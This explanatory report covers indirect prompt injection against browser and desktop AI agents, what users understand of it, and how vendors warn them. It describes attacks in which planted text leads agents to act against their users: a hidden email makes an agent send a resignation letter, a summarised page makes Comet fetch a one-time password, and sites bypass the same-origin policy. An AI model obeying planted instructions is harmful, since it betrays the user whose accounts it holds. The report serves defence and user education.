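# Do users know that an AI agent can be hijacked by what it reads?

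## How text that an agent reads can redirect it

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to take actions for a user, such as opening pages, sending email and filling in forms. A browser agent does this by operating a web browser, often while signed in to the user's mailbox, shopping accounts or bank. Agents have to read a lot of text that neither the user nor the vendor wrote, such as web pages, incoming messages and shared documents, which security researchers call untrusted content. In indirect prompt injection, the form that matters to users, a third party places text in untrusted content so that the agent treats it as an instruction. The agent has been hijacked if it then acts for the attacker instead of the user.

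Users can partly limit the damage a hijack does. They choose the agent's tasks, decide which accounts, files and tools it may access, and can often allow or refuse individual steps. How well they make these choices depends partly on what they think can steer the agent, and hijacking an agent through text it reads has no close parallel in the software most people know.

### One stream of text

A language model takes in a sequence of text and produces a continuation. When a user asks a browser agent to summarise a page, the software around the model combines the vendor's standing instructions, the user's request and the page's text into one long input. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) traces the agent's vulnerability to this step, because nothing in the combined input reliably separates instructions from data. Developers can label the parts,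 but the labels are just more input, and the model follows them only as far as it has been trained to.

An ordinary mail program can display the words "delete all my files" without deleting anything, because its commands are in its code and it treats the message only as text to display. An agent that reads the same words has to judge, mostly from the text itself, whose they are and whether to follow them. It can't ignore every instruction it finds, because it should follow some of them, such as a form's required date format or the requests in a colleague's email that the user has told it to deal with.

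Models have become much better at resisting planted instructions. Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, ran Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 under four sets of standing instructions, one of which told it to follow any notices it saw on the page. No planted instruction succeeded in any of the 24 runs. Saban concludes that the resistance comes from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. That is encouraging, but it also means the defence is learned, so it can work in one setting and fail in another.

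### A planted email and a resignation letter

*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI tested the agent in Atlas, its browser. OpenAI trained a second language model to play the attacker. That model would draft an injection, try it in a simulator, examine how the agent reacted and revise the draft, several times over. One of the attacks it found runs as follows.

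First, the attacker sends the user an email containing instructions to write to the user's chief executive and resign. The agent has not read the email yet. The only sign the user might see is a new message in the inbox, and the attack does not require the user to open it.

Later the user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent reads this harmless request, and the user sees it start working in the mailbox.

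While working, the agent opens the planted email. The email's text becomes part of the same input as the user's request, and the agent treats it as authoritative. The Atlas agent clicks and types in the user's own browser, so someone watching closely could presumably see the message open. The change of goal is harder to see because OpenAI does not show users the agent's full reasoning.

The agent then sends the resignation letter and never writes the out-of-office reply. Afterwards, the user can see that the reply is missing and can presumably find a strange letter in the sent mail.

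The user did nothing careless. They visited no dubious site, clicked no link, and asked for a task unrelated to strangers' email. OpenAI says it designed its agents to ask for confirmation before actions such as sending an email, but its written account of the demonstration mentions no such request. The company has since released a version of the agent that it trained against this class of attack. The resignation letter was one of the simpler hijacks the automated attacker found. Others ran over tens or even hundreds of steps.

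### What makes a hijack costly

Prompt injection does serious damage only when an agent reads untrusted content, has access to something valuable, and can act or send data out. In OpenAI's example, the agent met all three conditions because it read a planted email, had access to the mailbox and the power to write in the user's name, and could send email.

An attack does less harm when the agent lacks private access, outside reading or the ability to act. An agent that reads strangers' pages but has no accounts to use may return a slanted summary. An agent that has private files but reads nothing from outside gives an attacker nowhere to put the malicious text. An agent that reads both but cannot send, click or buy can do little beyond misleading its user.

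Browser agents tend to meet all three conditions by design. Anthropic notes that any webpage, embedded document or advertisement could carry malicious instructions, and that the agent can visit addresses, fill in forms, click buttons and download files. OpenAI lists forwarding a sensitive email, sending money and deleting cloud files among the possible consequences.

Access is the condition that users control most directly. They can hardly vet everything an agent will read, and the vendor mostly decides which actions it can take, but they can keep it out of their bank account. OpenAI recommends using the agent logged out whenever a task does not need an account. Restricting access also limits which tasks the agent can do, so an agent without access to a mailbox cannot set up an out-of-office reply.

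### Why a familiar site is no protection

Sticking to well-known websites, though a reasonable habit, does not protect people against text that redirects an agent. Franziska Roesner, a security researcher at the University of Washington, recalls that in the 1990s merely visiting a bad website could expose a user to attack, whereas people can now safely visit almost any site. This is largely because of the same-origin policy, a 1995 rule that stops one website from reading another's information, even when both are open at once or one is embedded in the other. A person can have a malicious page open in one tab and their bank in the next, and normally nothing passes between them unless the person copies it across. An agent that can read both pages and carry text between them may undo this separation.

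Roesner's team examined seven browsers with agents and reported in April 2026 that four of them gave attackers ways around the policy. The team carried out a working attack on ChatGPT Atlas in which one website stole information from another. The University of Washington's article about the study compares this to an advertisement on an email site that could read the user's mail. In Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity Comet, the team found the conditions for similar attacks, which is weaker evidence than a demonstration. Browsers that gave their agents fewer permissions were generally safer. Firefox AI Mode was the least risky, but it was also the least capable. The work was partly funded by gifts from Microsoft, which makes its own browser.

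These tests predate the models released in summer and autumn 2026, which resist injection better. I expect better models to help only in part, though this is a guess.

The same-origin policy is a fixed rule that a browser applies every time, but an agent with both pages in view relies on the model's judgement to keep them separate.

A site's good reputation also doesn't make what strangers post there safe. The researchers give the example of a Reddit page with an instruction for an agent to reveal the user's bank number on its next visit. The agent might well refuse when it first reads the instruction. But agents often store and condense what they have read, and once the instruction is in memory, possibly without a record of where it came from, the safeguards may not stop the agent from following it.

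Khodayari and colleagues counted how often outsiders plant such text on real sites. They confirmed 12,075 injections in a large sample of the public web. Of these, 2,124 were on only 25 hosts, in material that outsiders supply to a platform, such as job postings. Another 220 were on 81 hosts, in comments and other user posts. Site operators had added the remaining four fifths. A user can learn from the address bar who runs a site, but not who wrote the text on it.

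### How this differs from phishing

In phishing, the attacker writes to a person. Someone who receives a false invoice can check the sender's address, notice odd phrasing or phone the supplier. Many people still fall for it, but they were able to see the evidence.

A user may never see a prompt injection, even by reading the page carefully. About 70% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found were in parts of a page's code that browsers do not display, and styling concealed many of the others. David Kohlbrenner, co-senior author of the browser study with Roesner, says agents remain open to attacks "that human users wouldn't fall for". In *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, Cross (2026) cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which an injection could take data out without any action by the user.

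OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams and says that, like them, it is unlikely ever to be fully solved. That forecast seems right, but the comparison can mislead users. The usual advice about scams is to examine the message closely, while someone using an agent mostly has to judge by the agent's behavior, such as a detour, an unexpected request or a missing result.

### How often attacks succeed now

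Most attempts against recent models fail. Vendors publish their test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic reports that, among its agent safety tests, Claude Opus 5 improved most on prompt injection, and The Decoder gives the figures from the system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the company's strongest model at the time. Cross reports the score for GPT-6 Sol, the model for paid ChatGPT accounts, and 鲍, in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, reports the score for GPT-6 Luna, the model for free accounts.

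| Model | Test | Attacker's success rate (for OpenAI's own test, 100% minus its robustness score) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Anthropic, 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI, automated attacks | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 8.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol, October 2026 | OpenAI, automated attacks | 2.87% |
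| GPT-6 Luna, October 2026 | OpenAI, automated attacks | 4.20% |

Gray Swan, an outside security firm, tested Astra using 1,810 attacks across coding, tool use and computer use, so its results don't isolate browsing. Both vendors have released newer models since. The evidence for Google is thinner and comes from another security company, PromptArmor. PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark on which any attack against Gemini 4 Carbon has succeeded. That implies the model resists attacks well, but PromptArmor has an interest in presenting its benchmark as the hardest.

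The figures for 15 attempts give the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, so the chance per try is lower. If every try had the same independent chance *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and Astra's 8.5% would mean about 0.6% per try. But real tries are not independent. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 on screen-control tasks succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and that the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With independent tries, success would have been nearly certain by the 40th. Attacks evidently succeed within a few tries in some scenarios and keep failing in others. These figures also don't measure a given user's chance of suffering a breach, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes about OpenAI's earlier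 results.

Much higher published rates, from 42% to 98%, still circulate. Saban traces them largely to retired models and to the weakest model in each study. As recently as May 2026, though, attackers succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 50.7% against Sonnet 4.6 in Anthropic's tests of browser agents with safeguards off, according to VentureBeat. With safeguards on, the rate for Opus 4.8 fell to 0.5%.

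The attacker's skill seems to matter a lot. Saban's hand-written attacks succeeded in none of 140 valid browser trials against Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.6%. But Anthropic's adaptive attacker, which rewrites its attacks as it goes, succeeded against Sonnet 4.6 about half the time. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge with a result similar to Saban's, in which about 6,000 emailed attempts failed to extract a secret from an assistant running on Opus 4.6 with explicit rules against obeying email.

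An agent's resistance to injection also depends on the setting. When Saban put hand-written injections into skill files, which coding agents load for guidance, up to 40 of 40 attacks succeeded against Sonnet 4.6 and 79 of 100 against GPT-5.4. This is perhaps unsurprising, since skill files are meant to instruct the agent. But a user who has heard that browser agents now resist injection would be wrong to assume that every other agent does too.

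Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for injections and confirmed them on 9,676 pages, or roughly one page in 124,000. Many of these injections had purposes other than theft. In a larger set of 15,387 injections, which the team built by adding two other sources, about 4,000 aimed to protect a site's content from AI systems, 3,000 to detect bots and 1,500 to manipulate reputations. The team then tested injections on 13 models in 5,200 trials that asked the model to summarise a page. Smaller models that received the page as plain text complied most often, at up to 8%. Compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input kept the page's structure.

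One in 124,000 is probably an undercount, because the search looked for 3,963 known phrases and would miss an injection that used none of them. The search also covered only the public web, so it would not have found the resignation email, which an attacker who knows a user's address can send straight to the inbox.

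## What people believe about who can instruct their agent

A user who thinks an agent takes orders only from them has no reason to worry that a stranger's email could instruct it. It is unclear how many users think this, because researchers have rarely asked. There appears to be no representative survey that asks the public about prompt injection, by name or by description. According to *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), the result of an exercise with thirty experts, researchers have not yet systematically examined AI agents from the standpoint of users' security and privacy.

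Existing research includes surveys about related dangers and a handful of interview studies with about 20 people each. In these, people mostly worry about what a company does with their data and about the AI making mistakes, and few mention a stranger controlling it. But most of the studies were about something else, so a participant who never mentioned hijacking may still have known about it.

### What surveys have asked instead

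In a 2025 survey by the National Cybersecurity Alliance, 63% of respondents were concerned about AI-related cybercrime, 65% thought AI would make it easier for criminals to pose as someone else, and 54% thought it would make scams harder to detect. In all of these cases, a criminal uses AI to deceive a person. Someone can worry a great deal about that without having thought that a criminal could hijack their own AI and use it against them.

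Surveys about AI agents provide little evidence of who people think can instruct an agent. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026) asked 200 people to describe their concerns about agents with social skills. The most common concerns were lost human connection and data privacy, at 16.5% each, while 36.5% had no concerns. One in ten mentioned manipulation, but this referred to an agent influencing its user rather than an outsider influencing the agent.

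A reader poll on Android Authority, published with Horne (2026), *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach*, gives a similar impression. Readers chose their biggest concern when AI handles actions in apps. Of 890 votes, 42% went to privacy, 36% to reliability and mistakes, 15% to security, and 7% to no concerns. The voters selected themselves, and "security" could mean many things, so the poll is only an illustration.

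### What people who use web agents worry about

The most relevant interviews are reported in *PrivWeb* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). Before designing a privacy add-on for web agents, the researchers spoke to 15 people in China, 14 of them men. All were familiar with at least one agent that operates a screen or browser, and 11 had a master's degree or a doctorate. If knowledge of hijacking were widespread, one would expect to find it in this group.

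Many participants had no clear idea what data the agent collected or whom it shared the data with. Some guessed, without evidence, that the vendor trained its models on their data or kept it on a cloud server. Some believed that agents could collect company files stored on their laptops, which the researchers consider a mistake.

Data collection was the main worry, and ten participants raised it directly. They were concerned about screenshots, passwords and personal details on the page, and about companies reusing or selling this data. Participants also worried about errors, such as an agent hallucinating or exposing something private through an imprecise operation.

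The paper quotes only one participant, P4, on a malicious actor gaining control of the browser. P4 thought the attacker could open a webpage, send an email, and get into the user's email account. This fairly describes what a hijack can do, but P4 didn't say how the attacker would get in and may have been thinking of ordinary malware.

I wouldn't take this to mean that one person in fifteen knows about prompt injection. The interviewers asked about data practices and privacy risks, which steers people towards thinking about the vendor. Participants could still raise other dangers, and they mentioned hallucinations and illegal data sales. The concerns that the paper reports don't include text on a web page giving the agent instructions.

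The precautions they took fit these worries. One participant cleared the browsing history and session data so that the agent would find little to read, and another replaced the names in work documents with codes. Clearing session data usually signs the user out of websites, so it would also limit what a hijacked agent could do, although the participant was thinking of the vendor. Coded names would not stop a hijacked agent from sending an email.

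Users of ordinary AI tools have similar concerns. For *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI* (2026), Cao, Dong and colleagues interviewed 21 people, recruited without mentioning security or privacy. Nine wanted to know who could access their data. This is understandable, since most regular users in a UK survey, *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), did not know how vendors use their data.

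Fourteen of the 21 had chosen a tool partly for its popularity, and ten of them took popularity as a sign of better security and privacy. One reasoned that if he ran into a problem with a tool as big as ChatGPT, everybody else would too. This reasoning makes some sense for data handling, since a large company's lapses tend to become public. Popularity is a weaker guide to how well an agent resists hijacking. A popular vendor can afford more testing, but attackers also have more to gain from writing injections for an agent that millions of people use.

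### Expecting mistakes but not malice

In *Beware EviLLM* (2026), a study of people writing code with an AI assistant, 17 of 21 participants had definitely or probably considered that the AI might be wrong, but 13 had rarely or never considered that its output might be malicious. In *From Fragmentation to Integration* (2026), participants considered agents that would manage their privacy settings across many accounts. Some feared that one wrong action could spread through all the linked accounts. The researchers, not the participants, pointed out that a prompt injection could cause such an action.

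Errors and attacks call for different checks. If an agent makes a mistake in an out-of-office reply, it will probably be a wrong date, which the user can catch by reading the reply. The agent is very unlikely to resign on the user's behalf by accident. But an attacker chooses the action, so it can be harmful and unrelated to the task, and the user may never think to look for it. Someone who has seen an agent make only small mistakes may reasonably conclude that small mistakes are the worst that can happen.

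Some users do know that an agent can be hijacked by what it reads. OpenClaw is an agent that people install and run themselves, and it has a large following on Reddit. In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email*, Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) searched more than 25,000 posts from January to July 2026 and found 162 that described a concrete security concern. In one, a user correctly explains that a malicious email, webpage or document could make the agent leak data or run commands. The 162 posts are less than 1% of the total, but that only shows what people chose to write about, and most posts in any software forum are about getting the software to work.

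Even OpenClaw users don't usually seem to think about risk in terms of who can instruct the agent. The users in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) described risk as a matter of which files, credentials and networks the agent could reach, and they decided on that access when they installed it. One was afraid to connect it to company data and tools. Thinking about access is sensible, but it doesn't address who might misuse that access, and a user who decides at installation may not reconsider when a new task has the agent reading strangers' messages.

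### Why knowing about the vendor's instructions is not enough

A developer can also instruct a model through a system prompt, a set of standing instructions about, for instance, its tone or what it should refuse. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) surveyed 109 people and found that 43.1% knew such instructions existed, 45% had suspected it and 11.9% were unaware of them. So most of this group knew or suspected that the user was not the only one instructing the model.

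The figures probably overstate the general public's awareness. About nine in ten participants used AI at least weekly. The researchers also explained system prompts during the survey, and people can easily say they had suspected something once they have been told about it.

A user can know that the vendor can instruct the model without knowing that a stranger can. The vendor built the product, so it is no surprise that it sets rules that are part of the design and apply to everyone. A stranger's planted instruction has no such authority. Someone who knows that a shop assistant follows company policy would not conclude that another customer could redirect the assistant by leaving a note on the counter.

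People also have more chances to notice the vendor's influence than to notice an injection. They see it when a chatbot refuses a request or keeps to a certain manner, and it sometimes makes the news. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok produced racist posts, and the company blamed unauthorised changes to its system prompt. Users usually see no sign of a failed injection, and they may take a successful one for a mistake by the agent.

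Learning more about system prompts could even mislead people. Neumann and colleagues reproduce a diagram of the priority a model should give to the text it receives, with the developer's message highest, the user's next, and web results lowest. In the example, a search result contains an instruction to email the conversation to an attacker, and the model ignores it and answers the user's question about a basketball game. Developers train models to ignore such instructions, but the training does not always work. A reader of the diagram could easily conclude that models never follow instructions in web pages. No study seems to have tested whether people draw this conclusion.

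When Neumann and colleagues asked about the risks of system prompts, participants gave the most weight to biased worldviews. One participant thought companies might manipulate the AI to give answers that benefit the companies. These participants seem to think of the company when they imagine someone else instructing the model.

### Three mistaken beliefs

Three beliefs would each lead users to underestimate the risk. There is some evidence on how common they are, but it is mostly indirect.

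Asking a signed-in agent to summarise a page can be risky, even though the task doesn't involve sending or buying anything. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes a demonstration by researchers at Brave, which makes its own browser. They hid instructions in a page and asked Perplexity's Comet to summarise it. Comet then took actions in other accounts, such as fetching a one-time password from the user's email. It could do this because it still had access to the mailbox when the user had asked only for a summary. Newer models would resist many such attempts.

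The best evidence that people hold this belief comes from *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026). The researchers watched 20 students use Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's Edge browser, to look up information and plan a trip. The students most often thought of it as a search engine that runs a query and summarises the results. When asked about data use, they named no risk beyond a data breach, which could happen with any online service. A bad page can do little to a search engine except make its answer worse, so people who think of an agent this way would naturally assume that letting it read pages is harmless. This is an inference, because the researchers did not ask whether a page could instruct Copilot, and the students' view was roughly right for the tasks in the study.

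A user who believes that only the user gives an agent orders also has reason to treat any strange behaviour as a misunderstanding that rewording the request could fix. The students in the same study often blamed their own wording when Copilot returned the wrong thing. After a hijack, rewording the request doesn't remove the planted text, and the agent may read it again.

The survey by Neumann and colleagues provides direct evidence on this belief and suggests that few regular users hold it in its full form. A narrower version, that only the user and the vendor give the agent instructions, may be much more common. It would fit the PrivWeb interviews, but no study documents it. People can imagine outsiders influencing an assistant when the influence resembles something they know. For example, some of the students suspected that websites might pay to appear in Copilot's answers, as they do in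 search results.

Users can't avoid hijacks just by choosing sites carefully, because Khodayari and colleagues counted injections in job postings and comments on ordinary platforms. Security researchers now take this for granted when they design defences. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) and *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) both assume an attacker who controls part of a page but not the site itself.

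There is little evidence that agent users hold this belief. One person Cao and colleagues interviewed relied on reputable names to stay safe, but he was choosing an AI tool. One of the students thought .org addresses were usually more legitimate, but she was judging whether the information was true. The students as a group trusted Copilot's citations on matters of fact whatever site they pointed to, which suggests that many were not considering a site's reputation at all. Agent users may plausibly carry the belief over from ordinary web safety advice, but I'd treat this as a guess until somebody asks them.

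### Hearing of it, explaining it and recognising it

"Knowing about prompt injection" can mean at least three things: having heard the term, being able to explain how it works, or recognising that it applies to the task you are about to give an agent.

In a representative survey of 1,005 people, the German digital industry association Bitkom (2026) asked whether they had heard of older security terms and could explain them. Three quarters said they could explain what a cyberattack is, and another 18% had heard the word but could not explain it. I expect far fewer people could explain prompt injection, which is a newer and more technical term.

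These are also people's own ratings, which tend to be generous. In another representative German survey, reported in heise online's *AI fraud*, almost half of internet users said they could identify AI-generated content, but very few looked closely in practice. *Are You Sure?* (2026) recorded self-rated confidence before an experiment with 303 people, but such confidence may not reflect any of the three kinds of knowledge.

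People who can explain prompt injection may still not recognise when they are exposed to it. Asking an agent to set up an out-of-office reply, for example, doesn't feel like exposing it to strangers. To see the risk, the user has to realise that the agent will open the mailbox, that anyone can put text there, and that the agent can send mail. Someone who has never heard of prompt injection might keep an agent out of their inbox because strangers can write to it, and would be better protected than someone who can define the term but misses this risk.

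*Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026), a small study, suggests that practice can change how people judge their own knowledge. Ten people without a technical background used a tool to check an OpenClaw installation for security problems and fix them. Their average rating of their own ability to run such a check rose from 2.90 to 3.60 out of 5, while their average rating of their own risk awareness fell from 3.80 to 3.60. Participants explained that they had thought they understood the risks of AI assistants fairly well, but then discovered gaps.

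With ten people, that fall amounts to a total of two points across the group, so it means little by itself. The participants' explanation is more informative, though the check mostly covered settings such as passwords and permissions. Their explanation suggests that people who have never looked closely at an agent's security may overrate their understanding, and a survey of the general public would mostly reach such people.

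For this reason, researchers would learn little about how safely people use agents by asking only whether they have heard of prompt injection. It would be more useful to describe a task, such as answering email, and ask who besides the user could change what the agent does.

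## How vendors warn users

Few people seem to know that a stranger's text can redirect an agent, so a vendor's warning may be the first they hear of it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Perplexity, Microsoft, Brave and Opera all discuss the risk, but the clearest explanations are mostly in help articles and blog posts, which users can skip.

### The products as they now stand

OpenAI closed Atlas in August 2026, less than a year after launching it. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) that the company was moving its browsing agent elsewhere. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* directs Atlas users to the ChatGPT desktop app, which has its own browser, and to a Chrome extension. *Understanding prompt injections*, OpenAI's standing page on the subject, still recommends Atlas's logged-out mode, which users can no longer open.

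Anthropic announced the release of Claude in Chrome, formerly Claude for Chrome, to every paid plan in 2026 (*Claude in Chrome is generally available*). The company also sells Cowork, an agent that works with a user's files, apps and browser. Google offers an agent called auto browse inside Gemini in Chrome. Microsoft has renamed Copilot Actions in Edge to Browse with Copilot, which is reaching Microsoft 365 Premium subscribers in the United States first. A separate Windows feature, also called Copilot Actions, was still a preview for volunteer testers when Microsoft updated its support page in December 2025.

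Brave moved its AI browsing feature from its experimental version into all release channels in May 2026, still for early testing. Opera released its agentic browser, Neon, in September 2025, at first to a limited number of subscribers. Perplexity's browser was still called Comet when the University of Washington team reported on it in April 2026.

### Where users meet the warnings

Windows shows a prominent warning when a user switches the feature on. It's FOSS's *Microsoft's New Windows AI Feature Comes With Warnings About Malware* reproduces the dialog, which says that Copilot will be able to work with files in six folders, including Documents and Downloads, and that the feature is still in testing and "may impact the performance or security of your device". Nothing in the dialog suggests that Copilot could follow instructions in one of those files.

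Microsoft is far franker on its support page, *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), which explains that malicious content in a document or on the screen can override an agent's instructions, and that the agent might then send out data or install malware. Microsoft calls this "cross-prompt injection", a name that someone searching for "prompt injection" may not recognise. Only an administrator can switch the feature on, and this enables it for every user of the computer. A family member with an ordinary account may therefore never see the dialog, although newer preview versions ask before an agent opens the six folders.

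Edge users see a consent dialog the first time they use the agent. According to Microsoft's *Browse with Copilot*, the dialog covers how the feature works and the risks the user must acknowledge. Workplace users must also acknowledge a consent form, according to Microsoft's instructions for them. Both are static notices, so a person could accept one while planning a dinner and not see it again before giving the agent access to a mailbox months later.

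Anthropic and Google put their fullest explanations for users in help articles. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* has a section on prompt injection near the top, and its *Use Claude Cowork safely* explains the risk at greater length. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* covers it about halfway down, after instructions for starting and stopping tasks. All three articles are clear, but users have to look for them.

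OpenAI has written more about prompt injection than most vendors, yet little of it appears in the instructions for its current browser. *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* tells users to treat "website content as untrusted", to keep tasks specific and to stop if ChatGPT opens the wrong page or account. It does not explain what untrusted content might do, so someone who has never heard of prompt injection could easily take the warning about untrusted content as advice about false information.

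OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* covers a newer feature that lets websites offer functions directly to the agent. The document does mention prompt injection and "data exfiltration" (sending private data to an outsider), but it defines neither. It also tells users that instructions from a website "cannot authorize" ChatGPT to share information or take sensitive actions. This is a good rule for a model, but a reader could mistake it for a guarantee that the model will always follow it.

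Some products also warn users when they detect a possible attack. According to Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection*, the Gemini apps show a notification when content connected with a prompt looks suspicious. Comet does something similar and asks for confirmation before steps such as sending email (Evoke Security, 2025). ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant* also lists logging in and completing purchases as steps that need permission. These alerts reach people at a useful moment, but users don't get one if the software fails to detect the attack.

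The table compares the main warnings. "Unclear" marks points on which the public accounts of a product are too thin to judge.

| Product | Where the warning appears | Must the user see it? | Prompt injection | Concrete consequence | What the user should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's built-in browser (OpenAI) | Help page | No | Not mentioned | None | Keep tasks specific, check sites, stop if the agent goes to the wrong page |
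| Claude in Chrome (Anthropic) | Help article | No | Explained | Bank statements copied into a shared document | Use trusted sites and a separate browser profile, stop if behaviour is odd |
| Cowork (Anthropic) | Help article | No | Explained | A $1,000 transfer | Limit access, watch for unexpected steps, approve risky actions manually |
| Gemini in Chrome (Google) | Help page | No | Explained | Gmail messages sent to an outside service | Monitor tasks, read confirmation requests closely |
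| Comet (Evoke Security) | Alert on detection | Yes, if the software detects something | Unclear | Unclear | Confirm sensitive actions |
| Browse with Copilot (Microsoft) | First-use dialog and help page | Dialog only | Explained on the help page | A recipe page sends Copilot to collect sensitive information elsewhere | Monitor closely, avoid banking and identity data |
| Windows agents (Microsoft) | Setup dialog and support page | Dialog only, by the administrator | Explained on the support page only | Stolen data or malware, on the support page only | Understand the security implications |
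| Brave's AI browsing (Brave) | Launch post | No | Mentioned | Exposure of personal data | Bear in mind that safeguards can fail |
| Opera Neon (Opera) | Security post | No | Explained | Unclear | Watch the agent, pause or stop it |

Several products also show when an agent is at work. Google puts an icon on the tab, Edge shows a cursor symbol, and Neon surrounds active tasks with a subtle glow, as described in Opera's *Neon browser AI*. These signs help a user find the right tab, but they look the same whether the agent is following the user's instructions or an attacker's.

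### OpenAI's Elevated Risk labels

In February 2026 OpenAI began putting a standard "Elevated Risk" label next to certain settings, so that users would see the warning when choosing whether to change them. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) gives the example of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A developer who opens the internet access settings to let Codex look up documentation online sees the label with an explanation of what the setting changes, what could go wrong and when the access is appropriate. On the same screen, the developer can restrict Codex to a list of approved sites.

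OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels* says the label marks features whose risks the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address. The most common of these risks is prompt injection. The label has an orange icon, an exclamation mark inside a shield, and often a "Learn more" link. OpenAI's warranties for its generally available services do not cover labelled features, and the company tells people to turn them on only if they understand and accept the risk. It intends to remove a label once it judges the safeguards good enough.

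The two-word label could mean that someone else's text could redirect the agent, but it could just as well mean that the feature is unreliable or collects more data. Users have to read the accompanying text or follow the link to find out, so the quality of that text matters more than the icon.

OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* shows the labels on the setting that lets Codex use websites without asking each time and on access to browsing history. OpenAI explains that malicious page content can make Codex more likely to copy the history "somewhere unintended". Codex has to ask for history every time because that permission has no always-allow option.

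The same page recommends the extension for tasks in Gmail, LinkedIn and Salesforce that need the user's own login, but it doesn't label this use. OpenAI has a reasonable case for the difference, because Codex asks by default before using each new site, and one of the two labels marks a setting that removes this check. Still, a person who judged the danger by the labels would worry more about their browsing history than about their mailbox, even though the attack that sent a resignation letter needed only the mailbox.

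### What Lockdown Mode switches off

Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI announced on the same day, restricts what ChatGPT can do instead of warning users. It targets the last step of a data theft, when private information leaves the conversation. One way information can leave is in a web address. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that opening a link sends the full address to the website, and that websites commonly record the addresses people request. An agent misled into putting private details in an address could give them away just by opening it.

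With Lockdown Mode on, ChatGPT reads stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live request outside OpenAI's own network. This is a fixed restriction, and it works even if an injection has persuaded the model. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* lists the main changes:

- Web search uses stored copies only, so results may be old or missing.
- Agent mode and deep research, which compiles long reports from many sources, are off.
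- ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web, though users can still upload pictures and generate new ones.
- ChatGPT cannot download files for analysis, but it can still read files the user uploads.
- Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing space, cannot connect to the network.
- On personal accounts, ChatGPT cannot use connected apps to reach live services or make changes where this conflicts with the mode's protections. Its finance and shopping-agent features are unavailable.

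Personal users turn on Lockdown Mode under Settings, then Security, then Advanced security, and confirm the choice. A "Lockdown Mode" label then appears by the message box, and clicking it switches the mode off for a single chat. In larger organisations, an administrator creates a Lockdown Mode role, assigns people to it and chooses which apps they can still use. OpenAI advises against letting ChatGPT make changes through an app if an attacker might be able to see the result.

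OpenAI has widened the mode's intended audience. In February it described the mode as a tool for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and told most users they did not need it. Only enterprise, education and healthcare customers could use it. In June OpenAI began offering it to personal accounts and small businesses, and also recommended it for "moments" when a user would give up some features for more protection. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, notes that eligible accounts include those on the free plan. Availability still depends on the account and on OpenAI's rollout.

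Willison, who has criticised OpenAI's handling of prompt injection before, thinks the mode looks really good. It reliably blocks several routes by which data could leave, which no warning can do. OpenAI acknowledges that an injection in an uploaded file or a stored page can still make an answer wrong, and that data might still leak through enabled apps or a technique nobody has thought of. The mode does not change memory or the use of conversations for training.

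Lockdown Mode does not affect Codex's network access, and OpenAI has moved part of Atlas's browsing work into Codex. A user who turns the mode on after reading about browser agents might reasonably assume that it covers all of them.

The mode also suits some tasks much better than others. A person reading a confidential contract with ChatGPT loses little by turning the mode on. But it disables the agent that could set up an out-of-office reply, so someone who wants one would have to switch the mode off for that chat. The agent would then have access to their mailbox with only the ordinary safeguards in place.

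### The standard advice and the reasons for it

OpenAI mainly advises users to stay signed out where possible, give explicit instructions and check confirmation requests. Other vendors give similar advice, and most also advise watching the agent and keeping to trusted sites. Vendors do not always explain the reasons for their tips, and users who know the reasons can better judge when a tip will help.

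#### Stay signed out

In Atlas's logged-out mode, the agent ignored existing cookies, the small files websites use to recognise returning users, and could not log in anywhere without specific approval. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* explains that an attacker who got past the safeguards would be less able to reach the user's data or act in the user's name in this mode.

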